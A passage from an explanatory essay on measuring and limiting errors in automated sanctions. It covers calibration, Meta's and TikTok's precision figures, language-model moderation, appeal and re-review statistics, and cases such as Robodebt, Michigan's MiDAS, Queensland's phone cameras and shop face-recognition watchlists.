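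If there are too few reviewers for the whole range, they should start with the cases near 0.90. Review prevents the most loss there, because even the better of the two automatic choices has an average loss of 0.90. Cases at 0.35 or 0.96 can go without review at little loss.

Reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly ban 5% of innocent people and wrongly clear 5% of violators, the expected cost of a review becomes 0.3 + 0.05 × p × 1 + 0.05 × (1 − p) × 9, and the range of scores worth reviewing shrinks to about 0.54 to 0.96. The lower limit moves much more than the upper one because most people with low scores are innocent, and a reviewer may mistakenly ban some who would otherwise have escaped a ban. A reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes adds the cost of the review without correcting any errors.

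### Calibration

All of this assumes that p is a true probability. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so about 93% of listings that score about 0.93 should be counterfeit. Many classifiers produce uncalibrated scores, even when they are good at ranking listings from least to most suspicious.

Training data is a common reason. Counterfeits are rare, so developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of counterfeit and genuine listings to give it enough counterfeits to learn from. In that mixture, a score of 0.93 means odds of about 13 to 1 that a listing is counterfeit. If only 1 listing in 100 on the marketplace is counterfeit, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, and the same evidence gives odds of about 0.13 to 1. Marta's radio would then have a 12% chance of being counterfeit, and the marketplace should have taken no action against her.

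To check calibration, the marketplace can group recent listings by score, draw a random sample from each group and have experts examine them. Suppose they look at 500 listings that scored between 0.92 and 0.94 and find 350 counterfeits. The real probability in that group is 0.70, so closing the account has an expected cost of 2.7, compared with 0.7 for doing nothing. The marketplace can then replace each score with the frequency it observed. It has to repeat the check because counterfeiters adapt and the mix of goods changes.

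The operator should run the same test on a language model that applies a written policy. If the model gives a confidence score of 95%, the operator still has to measure how often verdicts with that score are right. If it returns only "violation" or "no violation", there is no score on which to set a threshold, and the operator can measure only how often each verdict is right.

A calibrated score can still be useless. A program that gave every listing a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated on a marketplace where 1 in 100 listings is counterfeit, but it wouldn't find any of the counterfeits. A score can also be right on average but too high for one group of sellers and too low for another.

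### Meta's published error figures

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram worldwide. This is a share of everything posted, and most posts are in no danger of removal. For someone whose post has been removed, the relevant figure is the share of removals that were wrong.

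The share of posts wrongly removed can be much smaller than the share of removals that are mistakes. Suppose people publish 200 billion posts and a platform removes 2 billion of them, 200 million by mistake. Wrongful removals are 0.1% of posts and 10% of removals. If the platform removes only 400 million posts, 200 million of them by mistake, wrongful removals are still 0.1% of posts but 50% of removals. A platform that removed 0.09% of all posts, all by mistake, could truthfully report that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of posts.

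Meta also published the second figure, estimating precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and stated that about one removal in ten was an error. But the highlights of Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), released in March, called the subject "enforcement precision" and repeated only the 0.1%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the end of the first half of 2026.

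A small percentage can also mean a large number of mistakes. If a platform wrongly removed 0.02% of 200 billion posts in a quarter, that would be 40 million mistakes, or more than 400,000 a day.

Meta estimates precision by sampling the content it has acted against and having people label each item as violating or not. According to its description of the method, *Precision* (2025), two people may review an item, with a third to settle disagreements, and the company expresses the uncertainty as a 95% range. Meta acknowledges that labellers make mistakes and that the measure covers most but not all enforcement actions.

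Labelling mistakes can make measured precision too low or too high. If true precision is 92% and labellers get a random 5% of items wrong, measured precision comes out at about 88%, because there are many more correct removals to mislabel than wrong ones. If the labellers know that Meta removed the item, they may lean towards agreeing with the removal, which would make measured precision too high. Meta does not say whether they know. The labellers also judge each item against Meta's own policies, so a removal counts as correct even if the policy is unreasonable.

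The platform-wide precision figure combines very different kinds of violation. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, according to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025). Suppose, with invented precision figures, that 300 million spam removals are 95% correct and 8 million removals for violence are 70% correct. Overall precision would be about 94%, and applying that rate to the violence removals would give about 450,000 mistakes, when there would be 2.4 million. When Meta counts wrongful removals, it avoids this error by measuring precision separately for each type of harm and adding up the results. A journalist or activist whose post about violence was removed would learn more from the separate figures than from the platform-wide average.

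An average can also conceal weak decisions within one category. If half of a platform's removals are 99% likely to be right and the other half 83%, overall precision is 91%. But if a wrongful removal does nine times as much harm as a missed violation, each automatic removal should be at least 90% likely to be right, so the platform should stop making the second half automatically. The threshold applies even to the least certain removal, and average precision is a poor guide to how certain that removal is.

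These figures are for content, and Meta doesn't mention account bans in its definition of precision, so 91% precision for removals doesn't mean that 91% of banned users deserved their bans. Bans could be more accurate than removals if an account is closed only after several removals, because one mistake may not matter, but they could be just as inaccurate or worse if a single removal is enough.

### A short failure in a long average

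Meta reported that its rate of mistakes was stable in the fourth quarter of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives "during a very brief period." The company's summary omits the dates, the number of people affected, which rule was involved, and whether Meta restored everything.

The missing duration makes a large difference. If a platform normally makes 400,000 wrongful removals a day, doubling that number for one day adds 400,000 mistakes, and doubling it for a week adds 2.8 million. Yet a full week of doubled errors raises the total for a thirteen-week quarter by only 8%, so a company that looks only at quarterly averages could mistake the failure for normal variation. With daily counts for each rule and each software version, the company could detect the failure within hours, stop the affected system and reverse its decisions without waiting for appeals.

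### Language models compared with human moderators

Large language models took over roughly half of all human moderation requests at Meta in 2025, and the company plans to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. Meta says that in tests since March the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. One insider says the models aren't ready, because they still remove or hide harmless content and oversight is too thin for such a fast rollout.

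If both of Meta's numbers hold, they describe a real improvement, because moving a threshold can reduce wrongful removals or catch more violations, but it can't do both. However, the "13% fewer" errors is relative to a human error rate that Meta has not published. If human moderators were wrong in 10% of their decisions, the models are wrong in 8.7%, and if the human figure was 2%, theirs is 1.7%. Meta also has not published how many test cases it used, how it selected them, which languages they covered, or whether "errors" includes missed violations as well as wrongful removals.

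Total errors could also rise, because software is cheaper than staff and a platform may use it to make more decisions. If the error rate per decision falls by 13% but the number of decisions grows by more than 15%, the platform makes more errors than before.

Testing a system against expert reviewers can also miss errors that the system shares with them. Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). The Decoder reports that the models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers and the experts used in the test share a misunderstanding, such as mistaking a dialect word for a threat, the model can learn it and the test will count it as correct. Part of the test should therefore use cases with outside evidence of the truth, such as an invoice or a confirmed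 account theft.

Meta reports a stronger result for adult sexual solicitation. Its detection systems caught more than twice as much violating material as human reviewers did, while the rate of mistakes fell by over 60%. If reviewers had removed 100 posts, 20 of them by mistake, the new system would remove about 174, about 14 of them by mistake. This would help both the users who want the material gone and those who lose posts by mistake, but Meta describes the tests as early-stage and gives no sample size. The same page reports an 80% drop in user reports of impersonation of well-known people. That may mean fewer impostors, but it doesn't show how many genuine fan pages or namesakes the system removed.

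Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Overall precision was around 91% at the end of that period. This fits Meta's claim that the models can catch more without making more mistakes, but doesn't prove it, because there was no comparison group and the precision figure is not specific to nudity.

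Individual cases are even weaker evidence of the error rate. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes a couple whose English-teaching business lost accounts with nearly a million followers, and a community organiser whose accounts Meta deleted over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Meta's spokesman replied that older tools had banned all five accounts that the *New York Times* had asked about. If so, the five cases are evidence neither for nor against the new models. The banned people had no way of knowing which tool had made the decision.

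Earlier claims have the same gap. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that enforcement mistakes in the United States have fallen by more than 75% since the company began trying to reduce them. That could mean a fall from 40% of removals to just under 10%, or from 4% to just under 1%. Some of the fall could also come from enforcing less, since a platform that stops removing borderline posts makes fewer wrongful removals. Judging whether that was worthwhile requires knowing how many violations the platform now leaves up. Meta reported that the prevalence of violating content stayed consistent in most areas. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose for nudity and graphic violence, and for bullying on Facebook, which Meta attributed largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. If that is right, the way prevalence was measured had changed,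 so comparisons with earlier quarters are unreliable and could err in either direction.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Appeals produce data without any extra work, but the data alone don't show how many sanctions were mistaken. Suppose a platform bans 100,000 accounts, 10,000 of the owners appeal, and the platform reverses 4,000 of those bans. The reversal rate is 40%, but it doesn't follow that 40% of all the bans were mistaken, or that only 4,000 were.

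If the platform decided every appeal correctly, between 4% and 94% of the bans were wrong. The rate is 4% if everyone who did not appeal was guilty, which leaves 4,000 wrongful bans. It is 94% if all 90,000 who did not appeal were innocent, which makes 94,000. Neither extreme is likely, but any rate between them is consistent with the appeal figures. If the platform sometimes decides appeals wrongly, the range is wider.

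Guilty people may be less likely to appeal, in which case the error rate would be well below 40%, but innocent people also give up because they never saw the notice, did not understand it, or thought nobody would read their answer. The mix of guilty and innocent people who don't appeal probably differs between spammers with hundreds of disposable accounts and pensioners who have lost a benefit.

The reversal rate also depends on factors other than the accuracy of the bans. A platform can lower it by rejecting more appeals. Making the appeal form easier to find may lower the rate by drawing more appeals from guilty people, or raise it by helping more innocent people succeed. A low rate therefore does not prove that the bans are accurate, and a good appeal process may be part of the reason for a high one.

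Reversals give a rough minimum for the error rate. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 87% of them by automated detection, and reinstated 8.36 million after further review. The reinstatements equal 4.8% of removals. If each one corrected a mistake, at least about one removal in twenty was wrong, leaving aside videos removed in one quarter and reinstated in the next.

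TikTok (2025) reported to the EU that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025. If this meant that only 0.8% of removals were wrong, it would be hard to reconcile with the 4.8%, although both figures may be correct because they cover different periods and regions. "Accuracy" may also include the videos that the systems rightly left alone, which would make the figure high for the same reason that banning nobody was 99.95% accurate in the base-rate example. Without TikTok's definition, nobody can compare the figure with Meta's 91%.

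### Random re-review

A better method is to re-review a random sample of sanctions, whether or not anyone appealed them. Suppose the platform re-reviews 1,000 of its 100,000 bans this way and finds that 80 were wrong. The estimated error rate is 8%. The standard error is the square root of 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000, or about 0.86 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of plus or minus 1.7 points. The true rate is probably between 6.3% and 9.7%, a far narrower range than 4% to 94%.

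This also lets the platform judge how well its appeals work. An error rate of 8% means about 8,000 wrongful bans, and appeals corrected 4,000 of them, so about half of the wrongly banned people are still banned. The platform would not have learned this from its appeal statistics.

At ten minutes each, 1,000 reviews take only about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one person. The margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of bans, so a platform with 10 million bans needs about as many reviews as one with 100,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many reviews.

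The quality of the re-review matters more than its size. Reviewers should not know the score or the original outcome, and they should have enough time to read the account's whole history. Even then, they can see only what is in the file. Marta's listing contained a photograph of a badge, and her invoice arrived only with her appeal, so a careful expert reading the original file might have confirmed the closure. For at least part of the sample, the platform should ask the person for their side. Otherwise it measures only whether its decisions fit the evidence it already had, and it will miss the mistakes it made because it didn't ask.

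To estimate how many violations it misses, the platform also has to sample people it did not sanction. It can take more cases from just below the threshold and fewer from the lowest scores, then weight each group's results by the number of people in that group. A simple random sample would waste effort, because nearly all unsanctioned people are innocent.

### Differences between groups

An overall error rate can be acceptable even when the rate for one group is far too high. Suppose a marketplace has 900,000 sellers who write in a widely spoken language and 100,000 who write in a less common one. In both groups, 1% sell counterfeits. The developers had many labelled examples in the first language and few in the second.

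| | Common language | Less common language | All sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of violators caught | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| Share of innocent sellers flagged | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.14% |
| Correct closures | 8,100 | 600 | 8,700 |
| Wrongful closures | 891 | 495 | 1,386 |
| Precision | 90% | 55% | 86% |

The marketplace could report a precision of 86% without revealing that almost half of the closures in the smaller group are wrong. That group makes up a tenth of sellers but suffers more than a third of the wrongful closures. It is also less protected from counterfeiters, because the detector misses 40% of the violations in its language. Lowering the threshold for these sellers would catch more counterfeits but close more innocent accounts, and raising it would do the opposite. Reducing both kinds of error requires better data or reviewers who speak the language.

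Meta (2026) announced in March that its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered around 80 languages. This means the new systems can process those languages, but Meta gives no error rates for individual languages. To estimate precision, Meta samples content in multiple languages and is confident that the result is representative of the world as a whole. A globally representative sample can still contain very few items in a small language. If it contains 20 removals in that language and all 20 are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The platform would have to draw a separate, larger sample for each language whose error rate it wants to know.

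When few annotators speak a language, as with the Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili datasets that EFF described, the people who label the training data may also label the test set. Their mistakes will then appear in both, and the measured error rate may be lower than the true one.

Even a platform with good data has to choose what equal treatment means. In the base-rate example, the same detector with the same false positive rate had a precision of 82% for one population and 31% for another, only because abuse was rarer in the second. If one group breaks a rule less often than another, an imperfect detector with the same catch rate and false positive rate in both must have lower precision in that group. To equalise precision, the platform would have to let the catch rates or the false positive rates differ between the groups.

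For an innocent person, the false positive rate matters most because it is their chance of being sanctioned. Precision matters more to a reviewer or judge deciding how much weight to give a flag. Platforms should measure both. They should also distrust the base rates they start from, since a platform that checks one group more often than another will record more violations in that group even if both groups behave the same.

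### What to publish

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for platforms that remove content or suspend users, already requires platforms to publish part of this information in transparency reports. Depending on the type of service, these reports must include the amount of content removed, account terminations and the accuracy of automated moderation, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*.

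These reports used to differ in format and categories. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common machine-readable templates from 1 July 2025. The largest platforms report every six months and other services once a year, with an exemption for most small firms. Each report is due within two months of the end of the period and must stay public for at least five years. A platform that corrects a report must mark the new version. The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026. Their categories match those of the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions, so outsiders can check the reports against the database, as described in the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

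A common template makes volumes easy to compare. Error rates are comparable only if companies also draw their samples and define a mistake in the same way. Whoever monitors an automated sanction, inside the organisation or outside it, should publish at least:

- the number of people checked and the number sanctioned, for each rule and each penalty, with account bans separate from content removals;
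- the share of sanctions that a random re-review found to be wrong, with the sample size, the margin and the definition of "wrong";
- an estimate of the violations that the system missed;
- the observed share of violations in each range of scores;
- error rates by language and for other groups that may be treated differently, with the size of each sample;
- appeals as plain counts (sanctions, appeals, reversals), so that readers can calculate the rates themselves;
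- every serious malfunction, with its dates, the number of people affected and the number restored;
- changes to the rules, the software or the labelling, with results under the old and new methods for at least one period.

Companies can object that details of scores and thresholds help people evade detection. A counterfeiter who knows that a score of 0.90 triggers a closure could test variations of a listing until one passes. This is a fair reason to give exact thresholds only to regulators and independent auditors. It doesn't apply to error rates, since a counterfeiter gains almost nothing from learning that 8% of last quarter's bans were wrong.

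## Establishing the facts before a fine, a debt claim or an exclusion

A person who is sanctioned disputes the facts of their own case, and an error rate calculated over thousands of sanctions can't establish those facts. Marta's marketplace closed her account because her photographs looked like photographs of counterfeits. It didn't first ask for the invoice, which was direct evidence of where the radio came from.

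The burden of proof determines who loses if the facts remain unclear. The standard of proof, which resembles the thresholds discussed above, determines how sure the decider has to be. Civil courts in English-speaking countries usually require a probability above one half, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In an automated system, the burden often depends on what the software does when somebody doesn't reply, a setting that few people think of as legal.

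### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian unemployment and student payments depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran an automated programme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had reported too little income. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, 2021). If there appeared to be an overpayment, the recipient had to explain the discrepancy. Anyone who failed to supply enough information owed a debt, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the final settlement.

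Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job and spends the next 13 on benefit with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. Suppose also, to keep the rules simple, that the first A$150 of fortnightly income is free and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. The software then calculates an overpayment of

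(1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 a fortnight, and 425 × 13 = A$5,525 in total.

She owes nothing. The tax figure and her own reports are both right, and the error comes entirely from the division by 26.

The same arithmetic can understate a real overpayment. If a man earns A$1,000 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefit, reports none of it and earns nothing for the rest of the year, he has been overpaid A$5,525. Averaging his income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight and a debt of A$2,275.

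Averaging works if income is steady, but for people on benefits it rarely was. An analysis of government data for the later public inquiry, summarised on the policy blog Austaxpolicy, found that fewer than 3% of people on youth payments who had earnings had a stable income over the year. The share was about 5% for Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, and between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight.

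The method also tended to select the people it suited least. People who correctly reported a steady income produced no discrepancy, so the honest recipients the software flagged were mostly those whose earnings varied. The annual total could not show whether a discrepancy came from misreported income or uneven earnings.

Officials had previously used averaging "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient" and alongside other information, according to the inquiry's report as quoted by the legal magazine LSJ. The department now planned to apply it to more than 850,000 possible overpayments from 2010 to 2013.

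### Who should have to prove the debt

Under Robodebt, the department required recipients to disprove debts it had not established. Someone who got a letter in 2016 might need payslips from 2010, perhaps from a café that had since closed. The department had legal powers to obtain the records itself, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

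Writing to the recipient first is defensible, because people know where they worked, they had a duty to report their income, and contacting every employer in 850,000 cases would have been slow and expensive. These reasons give much weaker support for treating a recipient's silence as an admission.

Suppose 1,000 people receive such a letter and 300 of them owe money. If 60% of those who owe money and 40% of the others fail to reply, the silent group contains 180 people who owe money and 280 who don't. Silence raises the probability of a debt from 30% to only 39%, which is below the civil standard. An agency that treated every unanswered letter as proof of a debt would make more false claims than true ones. The real proportions may differ, but people who owe nothing leave letters unanswered for many of the same reasons that they don't appeal.

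A fairer division would require the agency to obtain evidence of the recipient's earnings in the relevant fortnights, from payslips, payroll records or bank statements. If those records show unreported wages, the agency can reasonably expect the recipient to explain them. The agency might need to pursue fewer cases, but it could sensibly choose them by the likely size of the debt.

The timing of collection also matters. The Commonwealth, Australia's federal government, took money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. Waiting six months to collect a genuine debt of A$5,525 would have cost it about A$110 at 4% annual interest. Without that wait, a person who owed nothing could have lost the whole amount in the meantime. This problem led the Court in *Goldberg* to require a hearing before welfare payments stopped.

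### The court cases and the Royal Commission

Deanna Amato's case closely resembles the worked example. She worked full-time for six months, then began studying and claimed a student payment, but the calculation spread her wages over the whole year. The government conceded her case, and the Federal Court made orders by consent in November 2019. According to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the orders stated that there was "no probative material" to support the assumption of equal fortnightly earnings. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, reports in *I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice* (2019) that the government also acted unlawfully by adding a penalty fee and taking her tax refund.

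The penalty, 10% of the debt, needed even more evidence than the debt itself, because it required a finding that the recipient had failed to report a change in income. The later inquiry, in an extract published by Self-Employed Australia, criticised legal advice that seemed to assume such a failure whenever averaging produced a debt.

In a class action, the Commonwealth admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaged income alone. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Federal Court of Australia declared such decisions invalid where the government had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant fortnightly income. Averaging may therefore still be valid where someone has established that the income was steady. Later calculations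 based on proper records showed that some people did owe part of what the department had claimed.

In that settlement, the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunds. The judge doubted in 2021 that the evidence could prove officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and favoured a "massive" blunder over a conspiracy as the explanation. A public inquiry later uncovered thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had not seen.

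The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported on 7 July 2023. In the extracts Beach quotes, it found that in-house lawyers had raised concerns about averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, when it had become apparent that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal. The scheme continued for almost three more years.

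Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations covered automated decisions. It said agencies should explain in plain language how they use automation, offer a clear path to review, and make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also said staff should not start or continue collecting a debt while somebody is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows it.

The new documents also supported a claim for misfeasance in public office, the wrong of officials knowingly or recklessly exceeding their powers and harming people. Two class members sought to appeal against the first settlement, and the parties signed another in September 2025. The Commonwealth will pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

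If the government collected money from people on unlawful debts, they can generally take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. If it collected nothing, or no more than they owed, they can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt claim harmed them. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric condition. Some relatives of people whose deaths were connected to a debt can also claim. The administrator expects to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

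People whose debts were based on income details they supplied in reply to a Robodebt letter get nothing. Those debts had actual income information behind them, though the exclusion may still seem harsh because the flawed calculation prompted the letter. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The two settlements alone may cost it A$660.5 million, in addition to the refunds.

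### Michigan's automated findings of fraud

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), issued fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. The agency averaged people's wages over a quarter and treated the result as evidence of fraud. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains that it used the averages to conclude that people had worked in weeks for which they claimed no wages.

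If a worker earned $1,000 a week for seven weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining six weeks of the quarter, averaging spread her pay across all 13 weeks, at about $538 a week. She would appear to have hidden wages in the six weeks she claimed benefits.

The system sent claimants a questionnaire to resolve such conflicts. *Full UA Fraud Audit Responses* (2023), which concerns later claims from the pandemic, describes the same step as a way to investigate possible intentional misrepresentation. In the original scheme, people had ten days to reply, but the questionnaire often went to online accounts they no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. If they missed the deadline, the software could find them guilty of fraud without an employee reading the file. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so someone accused of taking $3,000 might owe $15,000,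 including the original $3,000.

An overpayment doesn't prove fraud, because fraud requires an intention to deceive. The claimant may have misunderstood a question, or the employer may have entered a wrong date. Neither a quarterly wage total nor a missed deadline can show what somebody intended.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Michigan's automated unemployment claims system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that a state review of some of them found the accusation wrong 93% of the time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives the number of people wrongly accused, which implies that the reviewers examined about 22,000 cases. The 93% therefore applies to less than half of the flagged cases.

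In a second review, the agency had examined 14,454 of 28,000 cases by May 2017 and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. Wage averaging accounted for 72% of these reversals, about 4,900 cases. The agency overturned wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which employers were often reluctant to do. The 47.5% therefore partly reflects how often the agency couldn't prove its accusation, and some of the people it cleared may have misreported their wages. Clearing them was still right, because the agency should have had the weekly figures before it accused anyone.

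In an early sign of trouble, the state auditor found in February 2016 that fraud findings had been upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds. The auditor later found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so many could not appeal in time. Those who did appeal faced long waits, with a backlog of more than 26,000 appeals in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

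In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the time limit for suing began when the agency took people's money, not when it sent the notice. In 2022 it held in the same case that claimants could seek damages for a breach of their due process rights under the state constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### What a traffic camera can prove

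A photograph of a driver holding a phone is much better evidence than an average of wages, because it shows the illegal act itself. Software can find the few relevant photographs among millions, and a person can then look at the same photographs.

Queensland has used AI cameras since 2021 to detect phone use and missing seatbelts. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) examined how the state manages the risks. The percentages below are calculated from the audit's figures for 2024, as reported in Seniors Discount Club's *AI image recognition technology used to detect traffic offences raises privacy concerns*.

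| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Cases for human review | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Fines | about 114,000 | 4.2% |

Human review makes Queensland's camera fines defensible. If the state had fined everyone the software selected, it would have issued about 24 times as many fines. The software makes the cameras affordable by reducing the number of cases people have to review. At ten seconds a case, reviewing the 2.7 million it selected takes 7,500 hours, or the work of four or five full-time employees, while reviewing all 208.4 million would take about 350 employees.

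The figures don't give a false positive rate for the software, because a reviewer may reject a blurred picture even though the driver was holding a phone. The figures also don't show how many of the 114,000 fines were wrong, or how many offences the software missed among the roughly 206 million assessments that no one reviewed.

A minister told the Queensland Parliament that the camera supplier sorts the images and does the first human review. The Queensland Revenue Office then reviews the remaining cases before fines go out, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The second review is important because a supplier has a commercial interest in its own software looking accurate. It is also worth paying for because the penalty for using a phone is A$1,209 and four demerit points from July 2025, according to CarExpert's *Privacy concerns raised over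 unfair AI-assisted mobile phone and seatbelt camera fines*.

The Queensland Audit Office found that the camera programme had not undergone the ethical risk assessment that state policy required. The transport department pointed out in its reply that it had introduced the system before the policy existed. That explains why there was no assessment at the start, but not why the department had still not done one.

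Even a clear photograph may not establish every fact that determines the penalty. In September 2023 Queensland's government announced that almost 2,000 drivers caught by its phone and seatbelt cameras had wrongly received double demerit points, and that 626 had lost their licences as a result. The drivers had broken the rules, so rechecking the photographs would not have revealed the mistake. That would have required a separate test of how the software calculated points.

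People can also misread a photograph. Tim Hansen, a Dutch IT worker, reported in early 2024 that he had been fined €380 for using a phone when he was only scratching his head, with his hand beside his ear as if he were making a call. Dutch officers review such images before issuing fines, so a human check had apparently failed too. Reviewers should be required to reject any case in which they cannot see a phone.

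Camera laws commonly presume that the registered owner was driving unless the owner names somebody else. This also shifts part of the burden onto the accused, but it is easier to defend than the burden Robodebt imposed. The authority has already proved the offence with a photograph, the owner usually knows who had the car, and naming the driver takes a few minutes.

### Face recognition in shops

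A shop that uses face recognition compares customers' faces with a watchlist of people it suspects of theft or other misconduct. After a match, a guard may follow someone or order them to leave. This is justified only if the person on the list did what they are accused of, the customer is that person, and staff approach the right customer. Documented cases include all three kinds of mistake.

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused it of using low-quality images, failing to test accuracy after deployment and training staff poorly. Rite Aid also had no procedure for tracking how often matches were false. A later system let employees report a "bad match", and the company required them to do so but didn't check that they did.

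Rite Aid's face recognition system generated thousands of false matches, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*. The State AG Report says the alleged consequences included store bans, public accusations, detention and searches, and that Black, Asian, Latino and female customers were especially affected. In December 2023 Rite Aid settled the allegations and agreed to stop using face recognition for five years, so no court tested the claims at trial. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology* adds that the company must set up a monitoring programme if it later wants to use such systems for certain purposes.

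Many recent British cases involve Facewatch, whose watchlists several retailers share. On its website, the company claims 99.98% accuracy and reports 50,288 alerts in one month, according to Știrile ProTV's *Mai mulți britanici au fost dați afară din magazine*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*. If 99.98% is the share of alerts that match the right face, about ten alerts that month were wrong. If it is the share of all scanned faces that the system handles correctly, the number of wrong alerts could be far higher, because nearly all shoppers are innocent. Either way, a correct match doesn't prove that the person on the watchlist stole anything.

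In April 2025, staff at a B&M store in Cardiff barred Byron Long, aged 66, after he was falsely listed as having stolen goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. The store's own video confirmed that he had bought and paid for a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026). Somebody could have watched the video before adding him to the list.

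Jennie Sanders of Birmingham learned that her entry concerned a bottle of wine, which she denies stealing. Știrile ProTV reports that B&M no longer had the video or any other evidence of the incident, but her entry was still active. A shop should keep the relevant clip for as long as the entry exists, and delete the entry when it deletes the clip. Keeping one short clip is much less intrusive than storing footage of every customer's visit for a year.

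In Warren Rajah's case, the error came after the alert. In February 2026 staff at a Sainsbury's in London ordered him out when the system had flagged another customer. The retailer blamed human error, not the technology. That may be accurate, but he still had to leave without his shopping. An alert needs to include a clear picture, and staff need time to compare it with the person in front of them. If they are still unsure, they can watch the customer discreetly. An obvious escort can also do harm, because Sanders found it humiliating when a guard proposed to accompany her round the shop.

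Sainsbury's suspended face recognition at a London store in August after staff ejected another customer, Matt Arnold. The OECD's *Sainsbury's Suspends Facial Recognition AI After Wrongful Shoplifting Accusation* (2026) attributes the ejection to a false identification by the system, though the summary is AI-generated. TechRadar's *Shaking from head to toe* reports that misidentified shoppers who gave evidence in the House of Commons in October had found no obvious way to clear their names.

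Nobody has published a count of wrongful exclusions in Britain. In *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026), the campaign group Big Brother Watch reports being in contact with 21 people over a year. That figure is a minimum, since it includes only people who knew to contact the group. The group also relays a former shop guard's claim that staff had maliciously added innocent people to watchlists. Requiring a second employee to watch the video and approve each new entry would make that harder.

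Clearing one's name can require giving a company more personal data than the shop had. Rajah sent Facewatch his passport and a photograph of himself to establish that he was not on the list. A company must avoid disclosing an accusation to a stranger, but if the record is an image of a face, a new photograph may be enough to find it. Asking for a passport also discourages people who have good reason not to trust the company with more data.

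### Testing with known cases before launch

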